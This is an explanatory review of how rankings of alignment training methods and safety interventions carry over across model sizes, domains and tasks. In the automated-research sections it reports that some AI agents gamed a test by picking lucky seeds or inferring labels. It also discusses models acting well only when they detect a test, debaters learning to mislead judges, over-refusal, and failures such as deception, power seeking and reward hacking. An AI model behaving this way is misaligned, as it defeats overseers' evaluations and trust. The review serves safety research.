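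Even so, some differences between small and large models are probably real. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models pretrained on more text gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Pretraining error also predicted a model's score after extensive reinforcement learning better than its score after SFT alone. If SFT's gains don't grow in the same way, a comparison on a lightly pretrained model will underestimate reinforcement learning. In Li's results, GRPO was level with SFT at 0.5B and 3.6 points ahead at 1.5B. This fits the pattern, but it compares only two model sizes.

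## Do rankings carry over from text to images, speech and robots?

Developers also use DPO, GRPO and PPO to train models that generate images, produce speech or control robots. On text, offline DPO usually does worse than online methods, while DPO on freshly generated responses roughly matches them. This ranking might not hold in other domains, but that is hard to check because most published comparisons stay within one domain. Between domains, the type of model, the reward and the training data usually differ too, and any of these differences could explain why the rankings in two papers disagree.

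### DPO beats GRPO at drawing with tokens

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and GRPO on Janus-Pro, which generates an image much as a language model generates text, by predicting a sequence of tokens that encode it. Each sequence therefore has an exact probability, so both losses apply unchanged.

GRPO and DPO used the same 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of detailed scenes with several objects. GRPO generated four images per prompt during training and scored them with a reward model. For DPO, the starting model generated four images per prompt in advance, and the images with the highest and lowest scores from the same reward model formed a preference pair. Computing time was about equal. With one of the reward models, DPO took 3.0 hours, half of it spent generating images, and GRPO took 2.9 hours.

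The experiment used five sources of reward. HPS and ImageReward were trained on people's rankings of images. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that ImageReward's training data contained 137,000 comparisons. UnifiedReward and a fine-tuned "outcome reward model" are multimodal language models that judge images. The fifth reward came from T2I-CompBench's own scoring tools.

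T2I-CompBench served as the in-domain test. The out-of-domain test was GenEval, which has short prompts that begin "a photo of".

| Reward | T2I-CompBench: GRPO | T2I-CompBench: DPO | GenEval: GRPO | GenEval: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageReward | 49.8 | 55.7 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.0 | 53.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
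| Outcome reward model | 53.1 | 55.1 | not given | not given |
| T2I-CompBench's own tools | 50.0 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 |

Tong and colleagues report that DPO's in-domain lead averaged 11.53% in relative terms, or 5.0 points, with a range of 2.0 to 7.8 points. The scores have no error bars, but DPO led with every reward tested.

GRPO's lead on GenEval is much smaller. The paper reports an average of 1.14%, and the gaps in its table range from 0.6 to 1.9 points. With GenEval's 553 prompts and four images per prompt, the standard error of an overall score is about 0.8 points, so two independent scores must differ by about 2.3 points to be significantly different, and none of these gaps is that large. GRPO led with all four rewards, but the comparisons use the same test prompts, so they are not independent.

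The in-domain result is the opposite of what Lanchantin and colleagues found on text, where offline DPO lost to GRPO even though its pairs also came from the starting model and the same scorer. The switch from text to images may partly explain the difference. But Tong and colleagues trained no text model for comparison, and their GRPO groups of four were much smaller than DeepSeekMath's groups of 64.

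### More images per prompt shrink DPO's lead

With HPS as the reward, Tong and colleagues then scaled up the training in three ways: generating more images per prompt, having GPT-4o write up to two new prompts for each original one, or running extra rounds of training. In each extra round, they replaced the reference model with a copy of the latest policy and used new pairs for DPO.

| Training | T2I-CompBench: GRPO | T2I-CompBench: DPO | GenEval: GRPO | GenEval: DPO |
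|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 images per prompt, 5,600 prompts, one round | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| 8 images | 51.1 | 55.2 | 80.3 | 79.2 |
| 12 images | 51.9 | 54.4 | 79.0 | 77.8 |
| 16 images | 52.0 | 52.9 | 78.5 | 75.3 |
| Twice the prompts | 50.7 | 54.1 | 80.3 | 78.9 |
| Three times the prompts | 51.1 | 54.3 | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| One extra round | 50.7 | 55.1 | 79.4 | 77.6 |
| Three extra rounds | 51.5 | 55.3 | 78.2 | 77.5 |

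(For DPO with 8 images, the paper prints a GenEval score of 55.17, which is the in-domain score. The subscores average 79.2.)

Increasing the images per prompt from 4 to 16 cut DPO's in-domain lead over GRPO from 3.4 points to 0.9. GRPO improved slightly, since a larger group gives a better estimate of the average reward, while DPO peaked at 8 images and then declined. As in reranking, the larger samples may have contained more images that the scorer overrated. At 16 images, GRPO also led by 3.2 points on GenEval and DPO fell below the untrained model, which is the study's best evidence that GRPO generalises better.

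DPO's peak at 8 images is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only one of the six subscores that T2I-CompBench averages. The subscore for the positions of objects jumped from 25.3 with 4 images to 36.4 with 8, then fell back to 25.9 with 16. The other five fell slightly between 4 and 8 images.

Tripling the prompts put DPO ahead on GenEval by 1.0 point. This reverses the order in the table, but the lead is within noise. Extra rounds added 1.4 points to DPO's in-domain score, while fresh pairs made a much bigger difference on text.

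Reranking scored higher on GenEval than any of these policies. Picking the best of four images with HPS, ImageReward or UnifiedReward gave scores of 82.1, 82.4 and 84.5, respectively.

### A diffusion model has no exact likelihood

Many image generators are diffusion models. Instead of producing tokens, they start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Many sequences of steps can lead to the same picture, and computing the picture's exact probability would require summing over all of them, which is impractical. DPO relies on this probability, so it has to use an approximation for diffusion models.

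Diffusion-DPO, the standard version, derives one from the evidence lower bound, a quantity that is never greater than the true log-probability. Suppose random noise is mixed into an image $x$ and the model has to predict that noise. Let $e_\theta(x)$ be its squared error and $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the reference model's. Apart from a weighting factor, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\,(e_{\text{ref}}(x_w)-e_\theta(x_w)) - (e_{\text{ref}}(x_l)-e_\theta(x_l))\,\big]\Big)$$

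The model's improvement over the reference model at removing noise replaces DPO's log-probability ratio. If the denoising error starts at 0.50 on both images, and training lowers it to 0.45 on the preferred image and raises it to 0.52 on the other, the implicit rewards differ by $0.07\beta$. But the gap between the true log-probability and the bound used in its place can vary from image to image, so the loss may not follow the true preference probabilities.

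*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes several related methods. These include Diffusion-KTO, the image version of KTO, and DSPO, which bases its loss on score matching, a technique for training diffusion models.

Reinforcement learning can avoid the problem by treating each generation step as an action. If a step includes some randomness, the model can compute the exact probability of the step it took, which is all PPO and GRPO need. But newer image generators often use flow matching, in which every step after the initial noise is deterministic. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding noise to each step while keeping the overall distribution of images the same.

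They also cut the number of sampling steps from 40 to 10 during training to save time. Compute is a bigger obstacle for online methods on images than on text. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that sampling takes far more compute than it does for language models because each image requires dozens to hundreds of steps. Offline DPO generates its images once or uses existing ones.

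Whether the likelihood is exact depends on the type of model, not on the medium. Janus-Pro, for example, generates images and has an exact likelihood. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a speech model that needs the standard DPO loss for the tokens that carry the content and an approximate DPO loss for the sound. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) notes that PPO works directly on robot models that output tokens, but not on flow-matching ones.

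### On a flow-matching model, GRPO wins

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO and raised its GenEval score from 63% to 95%. GRPO beat DPO, SFT and reward-weighted regression (a form of SFT that gives better images more weight) by a large margin, and also beat their online versions.

GenEval was an in-domain test this time, because the training prompts came from its templates and the reward came from similar automatic checks of objects, colours and positions. So the in-domain winner was DPO on Janus-Pro but GRPO on Stable Diffusion. Both models make images, so the medium can't explain the difference.

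DPO's approximate likelihood might explain the difference, but the reward and the amount of training also differed. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 5,600 training steps for Flow-GRPO, whereas the GRPO runs on Janus-Pro took a few hours. A direct test would train both kinds of image model on the same prompts with the same reward.

The winner among diffusion methods can also depend on what the test measures. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) compares Diffusion-DPO with SPO, which learns from preferences about individual denoising steps. Diffusion-DPO produced images that matched their prompts better, while SPO produced better-looking images.

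*A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) leaves DPO out of its comparisons because DPO learns from existing preference pairs instead of querying a reward during training. The paper suggests that DPO may be competitive when developers have many good pairs, and online methods when pairs are scarce but sampling is feasible. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

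### In speech, GRPO's clearest gain is in imitating the voice

*Align2Speak* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with offline DPO on Koel-TTS, a 380-million-parameter model that reads English text aloud in the voice of a sample recording. Like Janus-Pro, Koel-TTS outputs tokens, and its likelihood can be computed exactly. Both methods used the same prompts. GRPO's reward combined a speech recogniser's error rate on the generated audio with a measure of the voice's similarity to the sample.

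Guidance, in the table, is a way of generating speech that makes the model follow its text and voice sample more closely.

| Model | Character errors, no guidance | Voice similarity, no guidance | Character errors, guidance | Voice similarity, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.68% | 0.637 | 0.57% | 0.720 |
| DPO | 0.89% | 0.667 | 0.55% | 0.729 |
| GRPO | 0.56% | 0.759 | 0.53% | 0.783 |

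GRPO's lead in voice similarity is many times the published margins of error. Its lead on character accuracy is barely significant without guidance and disappears when guidance is used. An automatic score for naturalness barely changed.

The published margins come from five rounds of generation with the same trained models, so they leave out variation between training runs. The same speech recogniser supplied both the reward and the test score, and the test measured voice similarity with a smaller version of the network used for this in training. A listening test would be better evidence that people hear a difference.

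This order matches the results on text but not those on Janus-Pro, even though all these models have an exact likelihood. But Hussain and colleagues generated 12 recordings per prompt for GRPO and dropped its KL penalty, whereas Tong and colleagues started with four images. These differences in setup could matter as much as the difference between sound and images.

Speech developers sometimes use both DPO and GRPO. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained first with DPO, to stop it from breaking off early or running on, and then with GRPO, to improve accuracy and voice similarity.

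### On a robot arm, PPO beats both GRPO and DPO

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA, a model that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a robot's movements as tokens. The task, in a simulator, was to pick up an object and put it on a plate or in another container. The reward was 0.1 for holding the right object and 1 for placing it correctly.

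On the robot task, PPO did better than GRPO and DPO, which hardly learned it. In Spangher and colleagues' experiments on chat and summaries, GRPO did better than PPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO struggles with robots because each movement changes the situation the robot faces next. GRPO has no value model to estimate the expected reward from each new situation. Starting every attempt in a group from the same position didn't close the gap with PPO.

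The paper attributes DPO's poor performance to the sparse reward, which makes it hard to tell which of two attempts was better, and to differences between the recorded attempts and the situations the policy encounters in use. DPO learned only from recordings while PPO kept trying new movements, so the experiment doesn't compare the algorithms on equal data. It also used only two random seeds per method.

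PPO's advantage over SFT is better documented, with three seeds and the best SFT model the researchers could train. SFT stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations. PPO had a higher success rate in every test, but its lead varied widely. PPO succeeded 94% of the time and SFT 78% under training conditions, compared with 63% and 56% when strong distracting textures covered the objects and the arm, and 80% and 34% when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose.

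### With equal robot data, the order is less stable

*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) compared explicit and implicit rewards more directly. Both versions learned from the same preferences between pairs of short recordings of a simulated robot, and both trained the policy with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The explicit version first fitted a separate reward network.

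The implicit version used the Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation. Subtracting the discounted value of the next situation leaves the reward for that action alone:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next situation, $V$ the value of $s'$, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. Hejna and Sadigh adjusted $Q$ until the rewards it implied fitted the labels, so they didn't need a reward network.

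They tested both versions on five tasks with 500 to 4,000 pairs. On one task, pressing a button, which version did better depended on the number of pairs. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Preference pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 66.0 | 49.3 | 54.7 | 78.3 |
| Implicit reward | 53.3 | 60.1 | 70.2 | 90.2 |

This looks like the crossing that Nika and colleagues' bounds predict for RLHF and DPO. But the gaps at 500 and 4,000 pairs are barely significant with five seeds per method, and they are two of 20 comparisons. None of the other four tasks shows a clear crossing.

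Tuning had a larger effect. On one benchmark with a simulated hopping robot, the implicit version scored 74.5, while an earlier paper reported 57.8 for a method with an explicit reward. That method scored 103.0 after Hejna and Sadigh tuned it carefully and added data augmentation.

### The same recordings as numbers and as pictures

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) comes closest to varying only the medium. It introduces CPL, a relative of DPO that trains a robot's policy directly on pairs of recordings. It compares CPL with P-IQL, which fits an explicit reward model and then applies offline reinforcement learning. The policies first received the positions of the robot and the objects as a list of numbers, and in a second set of runs they received the same recordings as small images.

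Switching the input from numbers to images shrank CPL's lead but didn't reverse the ranking. With one comparison for every two recordings, CPL did best on five of six tasks when the input was numbers and roughly tied with P-IQL when it was images. When the labels covered every possible pair of recordings, CPL still led on four of the six tasks with images.

Even this test didn't isolate the effect of the medium. The image runs used a different network and shifted the images at random during training, which isn't possible with a list of numbers. The paper attributes much of P-IQL's improvement to these shifts. The output in both cases was a robot's movements, so the experiment provides little evidence about switching from writing text to drawing pictures.

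*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) later found the opposite ranking on the same six tasks with new data. It largely reproduced CPL's results on the original recordings, then made new recordings, with four different datasets for each task. P-IQL beat CPL in 23 of the 24 new comparisons. On the task of picking an object out of a bin, CPL had originally succeeded 80% of the time. On the comparable new dataset, it succeeded 23% of the time and P-IQL 62%.

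The paper argues that CPL does worse when recordings come from policies of different skill, because it assumes they all come from the best policy. That can't be the whole explanation, since P-IQL also won 11 of the 12 comparisons in which all recordings came from policies of one skill level.

Several smaller changes may have contributed. The original dataset cut off each recording once the robot succeeded, while the new datasets kept the rest. The new labels may be noisier. The listed settings use 25% dropout for reproducing CPL but none for the new runs. Papers on different media usually differ by more than this, so a different winner is weak evidence that the medium matters.

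## How far can conclusions about safety methods be generalised?

A developer choosing a method to make a large model safer often has only results from smaller models, other datasets or other kinds of failure. What those results justify depends on the claim. Suppose a method cuts the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, from 40% to 20%. Someone might claim that:

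- the method helps, because the rate fell;
- it helps more than its rivals, because at the same cost they leave the rate above 20%;
- it helps enough, because a 20% rate is acceptable for the planned use.

A method helps on a new model if the failure has the same cause there and the model has whatever the method relies on, but neither condition is guaranteed. A model can lie because a user pressures it or because its instructions tell it to, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that a fix for one may not work for the other. Training data can also suit one family of models better than another. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the safety dataset STAR-1 helped a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 more than it helped a Granite model, and suggests this is because the dataset is closer to what DeepSeek-derived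 models produce.

A finding that one alignment technique outperforms others generalises to new data, scales or domains only if the techniques respond to the change in similar ways, and often they don't. Filtering the SafeRLHF pairs reduced PPO's helpfulness far more than DPO's, and SimPO went from last to first when Li moved to a larger model.

Whether a safety method is good enough depends on how many failures remain and how much harm each one can do. Both can differ between a chatbot and an agent with access to a company's systems. The highest-ranked method may still not be good enough, and if several methods are, it hardly matters which of them ranks first.

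### Each kind of task favoured a different technique

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model as a stand-in for the human. It labelled examples, with some mistakes, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

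$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap between them.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were classification on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and reward modelling on the preference data used for ChatGPT.

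| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Best technique | Its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | Bootstrapping | Clear gains, especially for larger students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Generative fine-tuning | 10 to 20 points more |

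Plain fine-tuning on the weak labels helped almost everywhere, but the best way to improve on it changed with the task. The reason is fairly clear for the confidence loss, which reinforces the student model's own predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. This helps when the student is much more capable than the supervisor. With small students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, so its rank also depended on model size.

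Bootstrapping trains a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next. In chess, plain fine-tuning worked across small gaps in size and failed across large ones, so several small steps did better than one big one. Large gaps did not cause this problem on the language tasks or in reward modelling. In early tests, bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

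Generative fine-tuning first trains the student on the text of the responses, without information about which ones people preferred. This is meant to make the relevant features more prominent before the student is trained on the weak labels.

These methods did not close most of the gap in reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF. Even when Burns and colleagues also stopped training at the best point, which they could identify only by using the correct labels, the student recovered just 30 to 40% of the gap.

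They also warn that their setup may be too easy. Future models may imitate human mistakes more readily than these students imitated a small model's mistakes. The students' pretraining data also included human-level answers to many of the tasks, but nobody can supply superhuman answers for a future model's pretraining.

Later work narrows the conditions under which a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds which imply that the weak model must generalise well and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, and that the strong model shouldn't train on its labels for too long. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lets the strong model decide when it needs the weak labels. This worked in all of the paper's experiments, but the weak and strong models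 differed only in size. Future models may also differ in reasoning and planning.

### Debate beats consultancy until the consultant can choose a side

Another approach is to help the weaker judge. In consultancy, a stronger model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strengths judged.

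Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task, including reading comprehension, maths, logic and questions about images. The ranking seems to generalise across tasks, but it comes from a setup in which the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states the same condition when summarising the experiments with human and model judges.

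The condition matters because a debate always includes someone arguing for the right answer, and a consultancy may not. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time after a debate, 95% of the time after a consultant argues for the truth, and 30% of the time after a consultant argues for a falsehood. If the consultant is right half the time, consultancy gives 62.5% accuracy, well below debate. If the consultant is right 88% of the time, consultancy gives 87%, which is better than debate. The ranking changes when the consultant is right about 77% of the time.

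In the experiments, when the consultant could choose its answer, it chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions, and judges reached more accurate verdicts on those tasks with consultancy than with debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy.

Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure for safety, though. When the stronger model had picked the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often in a debate than in a consultancy. Consultants were about equally convincing when they were right and when they were wrong, so training on the judges' verdicts could reinforce the consultants' mistakes. The better method therefore depends on whether the developer cares more about average accuracy or about catching errors.

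Debate also has to beat the judge answering alone, and whether it did depended on the judge. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro judging copies of itself, did better alone. GPT-3.5 did better with a debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to benefit, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was already as capable as the debaters. Their explanation is sensible, but the only result in favour of debate is a marginal one among several comparisons.

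These experiments prompted the models without training them. A debater trained against a judge might argue more honestly or learn to mislead it, and the ranking could change in either case. The size of the ability gap matters too. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that models the chance of successful oversight as a function of that gap.

### Ten failures, and methods found by automated search

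Chen and colleagues tested safety training on a wider range of failures than most studies cover. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce ten failures in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini |
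| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
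| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method could train for about 30 minutes on one GPU and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. Its score was the geometric mean of the shares of the possible improvement it achieved on three to five benchmarks. With only two benchmarks, for example, shares of 40% and 10% would give a score of 20%. A method that brings no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

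The top method for every failure beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues also ran a leading method for each failure on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. This is good evidence that the methods help beyond the model and benchmarks used to find them. But the unseen benchmarks tested the same cause of failure in new scenarios, so they don't show that a fix for one failure works on another.

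The evidence that these methods beat rivals is weaker. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours of search. But the researchers had at most eight hours per idea and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winner was also the best of roughly 150 methods, so its score was probably inflated by luck. If scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it was, compared with about 3 points for the best of four. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

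The tests on larger models compared the agents' methods only against a baseline of no extra training. They show that the methods still helped at the larger size, but not whether they still outperformed the human ideas.

The agents also settled on different training methods for different failures. On power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. On sycophancy, 98% trained the model on answers it had given when the user applied no pressure. These choices followed the published literature, so popularity alone doesn't show which technique was best. But on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from SFT to preference optimisation partway through because it scored better.

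### A better benchmark score can mean a worse audit

Whether gains carried over to other benchmarks depended heavily on optimising for several at once. When agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on it, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. Similarly, when three teams each optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark, the average changes on the benchmarks they hadn't used were close to zero.

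Chen and colleagues also audited some methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For two failures, they audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard.

| Failure | Untrained model | Lowest 1% | Lowest 10% | Middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
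| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Every method in the table had a positive benchmark score, but the method ranked lowest for deception made the model worse under audit. The middle and top-ranked methods were about equally safe, with differences within noise. The benchmarks could separate poor methods from decent ones, but not decent ones from the best.

In another experiment, the agents could train only methods that a judge considered novel. On sycophancy, the novel method scored better than the original winner on the benchmarks but worse under audit, where it was barely better than no training. On power seeking, the two methods scored about the same on the benchmarks, but the novel one was much safer under audit. These results are only suggestive because each condition had one search, but they show how benchmark scores can lead to choosing the wrong method.

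It is also unclear from the winners' scores whether they help enough. An audit score of 5.7 for deception is still above the middle of the scale. All ten winning models got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These models passed the check for lost abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### Two trials on production models

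Two 2026 projects tried automated methods on Anthropic's own models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studied the weak supervision problem with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap on chat preferences. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents recovered 97% in five days. However, the agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked, and some used this to pick lucky random seeds or work out the labels, so the 97% may be inflated.

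Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' methods on other tasks, allowing changes only to the settings. The best one also worked for checking maths and code. The other worked for maths but failed for code, because it relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code.

A third trial, on Claude Sonnet 4, used a method that had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models. The method estimates how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example and corrects the labels accordingly. The improvement was 0.5 points, within noise. The corrections depend on the untrained model's own preferences between responses, which were too weak on production data to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for these preferences too crudely, so a better version might still work.

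Chen and colleagues had more success with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent was optimising for this same audit, so the score may overstate how much the model improved elsewhere.

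Wen and colleagues carried over a finished method from a small model, whereas Chen and colleagues carried over only the search procedure and let the agent look for data that suited the new model. Searching on the model that needs fixing may be more reliable than reusing the method that worked best on another model, but two trials on different problems can't establish that.

Longer searches on two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, give some support for generalising. Twelve agents spent a week on each model, working on ten kinds of harm at once, including several outside the original ten failures. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger. One rejected method for the 32-billion-parameter model had more than twice the winner's combined safety score but made the model refuse more harmless requests, so a developer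 who didn't check for such refusals would have ranked it above the winner.

### Rare failures and recognisable tests

Safety results may be harder to transfer than results on chat or maths because the tests are often small. The benchmarks Chen and colleagues used had about 200 examples on average, and the smallest had 25. When scores are near 50%, two independent results must differ by about 10 percentage points to be statistically significant with 200 examples, and by about 28 with 25.

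The failures that matter most may also be rare. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, an audit of 548 conversations, the number used on the two larger open models, will miss it about 95% of the time. A researcher comparing two methods would need roughly 470,000 conversations for each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000.

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose models with plenty of room for improvement on every benchmark, so their results concern common failures. A method that works on these might not affect a rare failure with a different cause. They also note that some failures may appear only during days of agentic work, which makes each trial slow and expensive. They did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

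A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. In the runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model show more signs of having detected a test. But the judge could find those signs only in the conversation, and a model might detect a test without any sign of this in its replies. Results from small models that rarely detect tests are poor evidence about this problem in larger ones.

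All of this makes it easier to conclude wrongly that a method helps enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A developer would then be confident in an unsafe model.

### The case for expecting results to carry over

Even so, some methods have kept their advantage across models and tasks. Students trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperformed that supervisor across almost all the model sizes and tasks that Burns and colleagues tried. The confidence loss helped more as the student grew relative to its supervisor, which matters for supervising stronger models. The best method in Wen and colleagues' study worked on three kinds of task. In Chen and colleagues' study, the methods for all ten failures still helped on larger models.

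A plausible reason for this is that about 74% of the methods Chen and colleagues' agents proposed used the target model's own responses as training data. Running such a method on a larger model produces new data suited to that model, which should avoid some of the mismatch seen with fixed datasets such as STAR-1.

Most of these results compare a method with no extra training or with a simple baseline. They are evidence that a method that helps in several different settings will also help in a new one, at least if it isn't too different from the others. They provide much less support for choosing one good method over another. Tests that increase model size by at most 4.7 times also provide little evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

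### Can experts predict the winner without a trial?

If experienced researchers could tell which methods will carry over, developers could skip some expensive trials. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured something close to this in *TASTE*, where ten AI safety researchers scored 135 model-written research proposals, first alone and then again after discussing them in pairs.

Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers were strongly confident about after discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a clear gap between the two scores, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%, but that figure applies to the easier cases left after filtering.

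The largest named source of disagreement, at 23%, was differing expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Experts therefore disagree most about what a developer would want them to predict. The labels also record researchers' preferences between proposals rather than the results of trying them, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the experts were right.

More time per proposal might help. The schedule allowed about ten minutes for each, including discussion, and a commenter on the *TASTE* announcement argued that this was too little to form a considered opinion.

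AI judges did worse, with the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matching the researchers' preferences 60% of the time (standard error about 5 points). In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which asks models to judge machine learning proposals before any experiment, Llama 3.3 70B recognised all the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the weak proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones.

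The human ideas in Chen and colleagues' study test expert prediction more directly. Each researcher chose the failure they were most confident of reducing, and a second expert reviewed every idea. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's other abilities and scored above zero. The scoring was harsh, because an idea got zero if even one benchmark did not improve, and some of those ideas may have helped on the other benchmarks. But neither the researchers nor their reviewers had identified the ideas' weak points before someone trained the model.

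## How should methods be compared?

Since experts can't reliably predict which methods will work, developers still need trials. But some of the reversals described so far came from how the trials were run. PPO lost to iterative DPO on code until Xu and colleagues changed its settings, and SimPO may have trailed on small models partly because Li gave it DPO's $\beta$. Researchers have to rule out such causes before attributing a change in ranking to data, scale or domain.

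### The winner can depend on how many settings each method gets

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, tried 50 random settings for each of two text classifiers on a sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy if a researcher tried fewer than 10 settings, but a convolutional neural network did better with more.

They didn't need extra training runs to find this out. Let $F(v)$ be the share of the tested settings that score $v$ or less, and $F(v^-)$ the share that score strictly less. All of $n$ random settings score $v$ or less with probability $F(v)^n$, so the expected score of the best one is

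$$\sum_v v\,\big[F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n\big]$$

Suppose method A scores 60% with any setting, while method B scores 65% with one setting in ten and 50% with the rest.

| Settings tried | A, expected best | B, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 56.1 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
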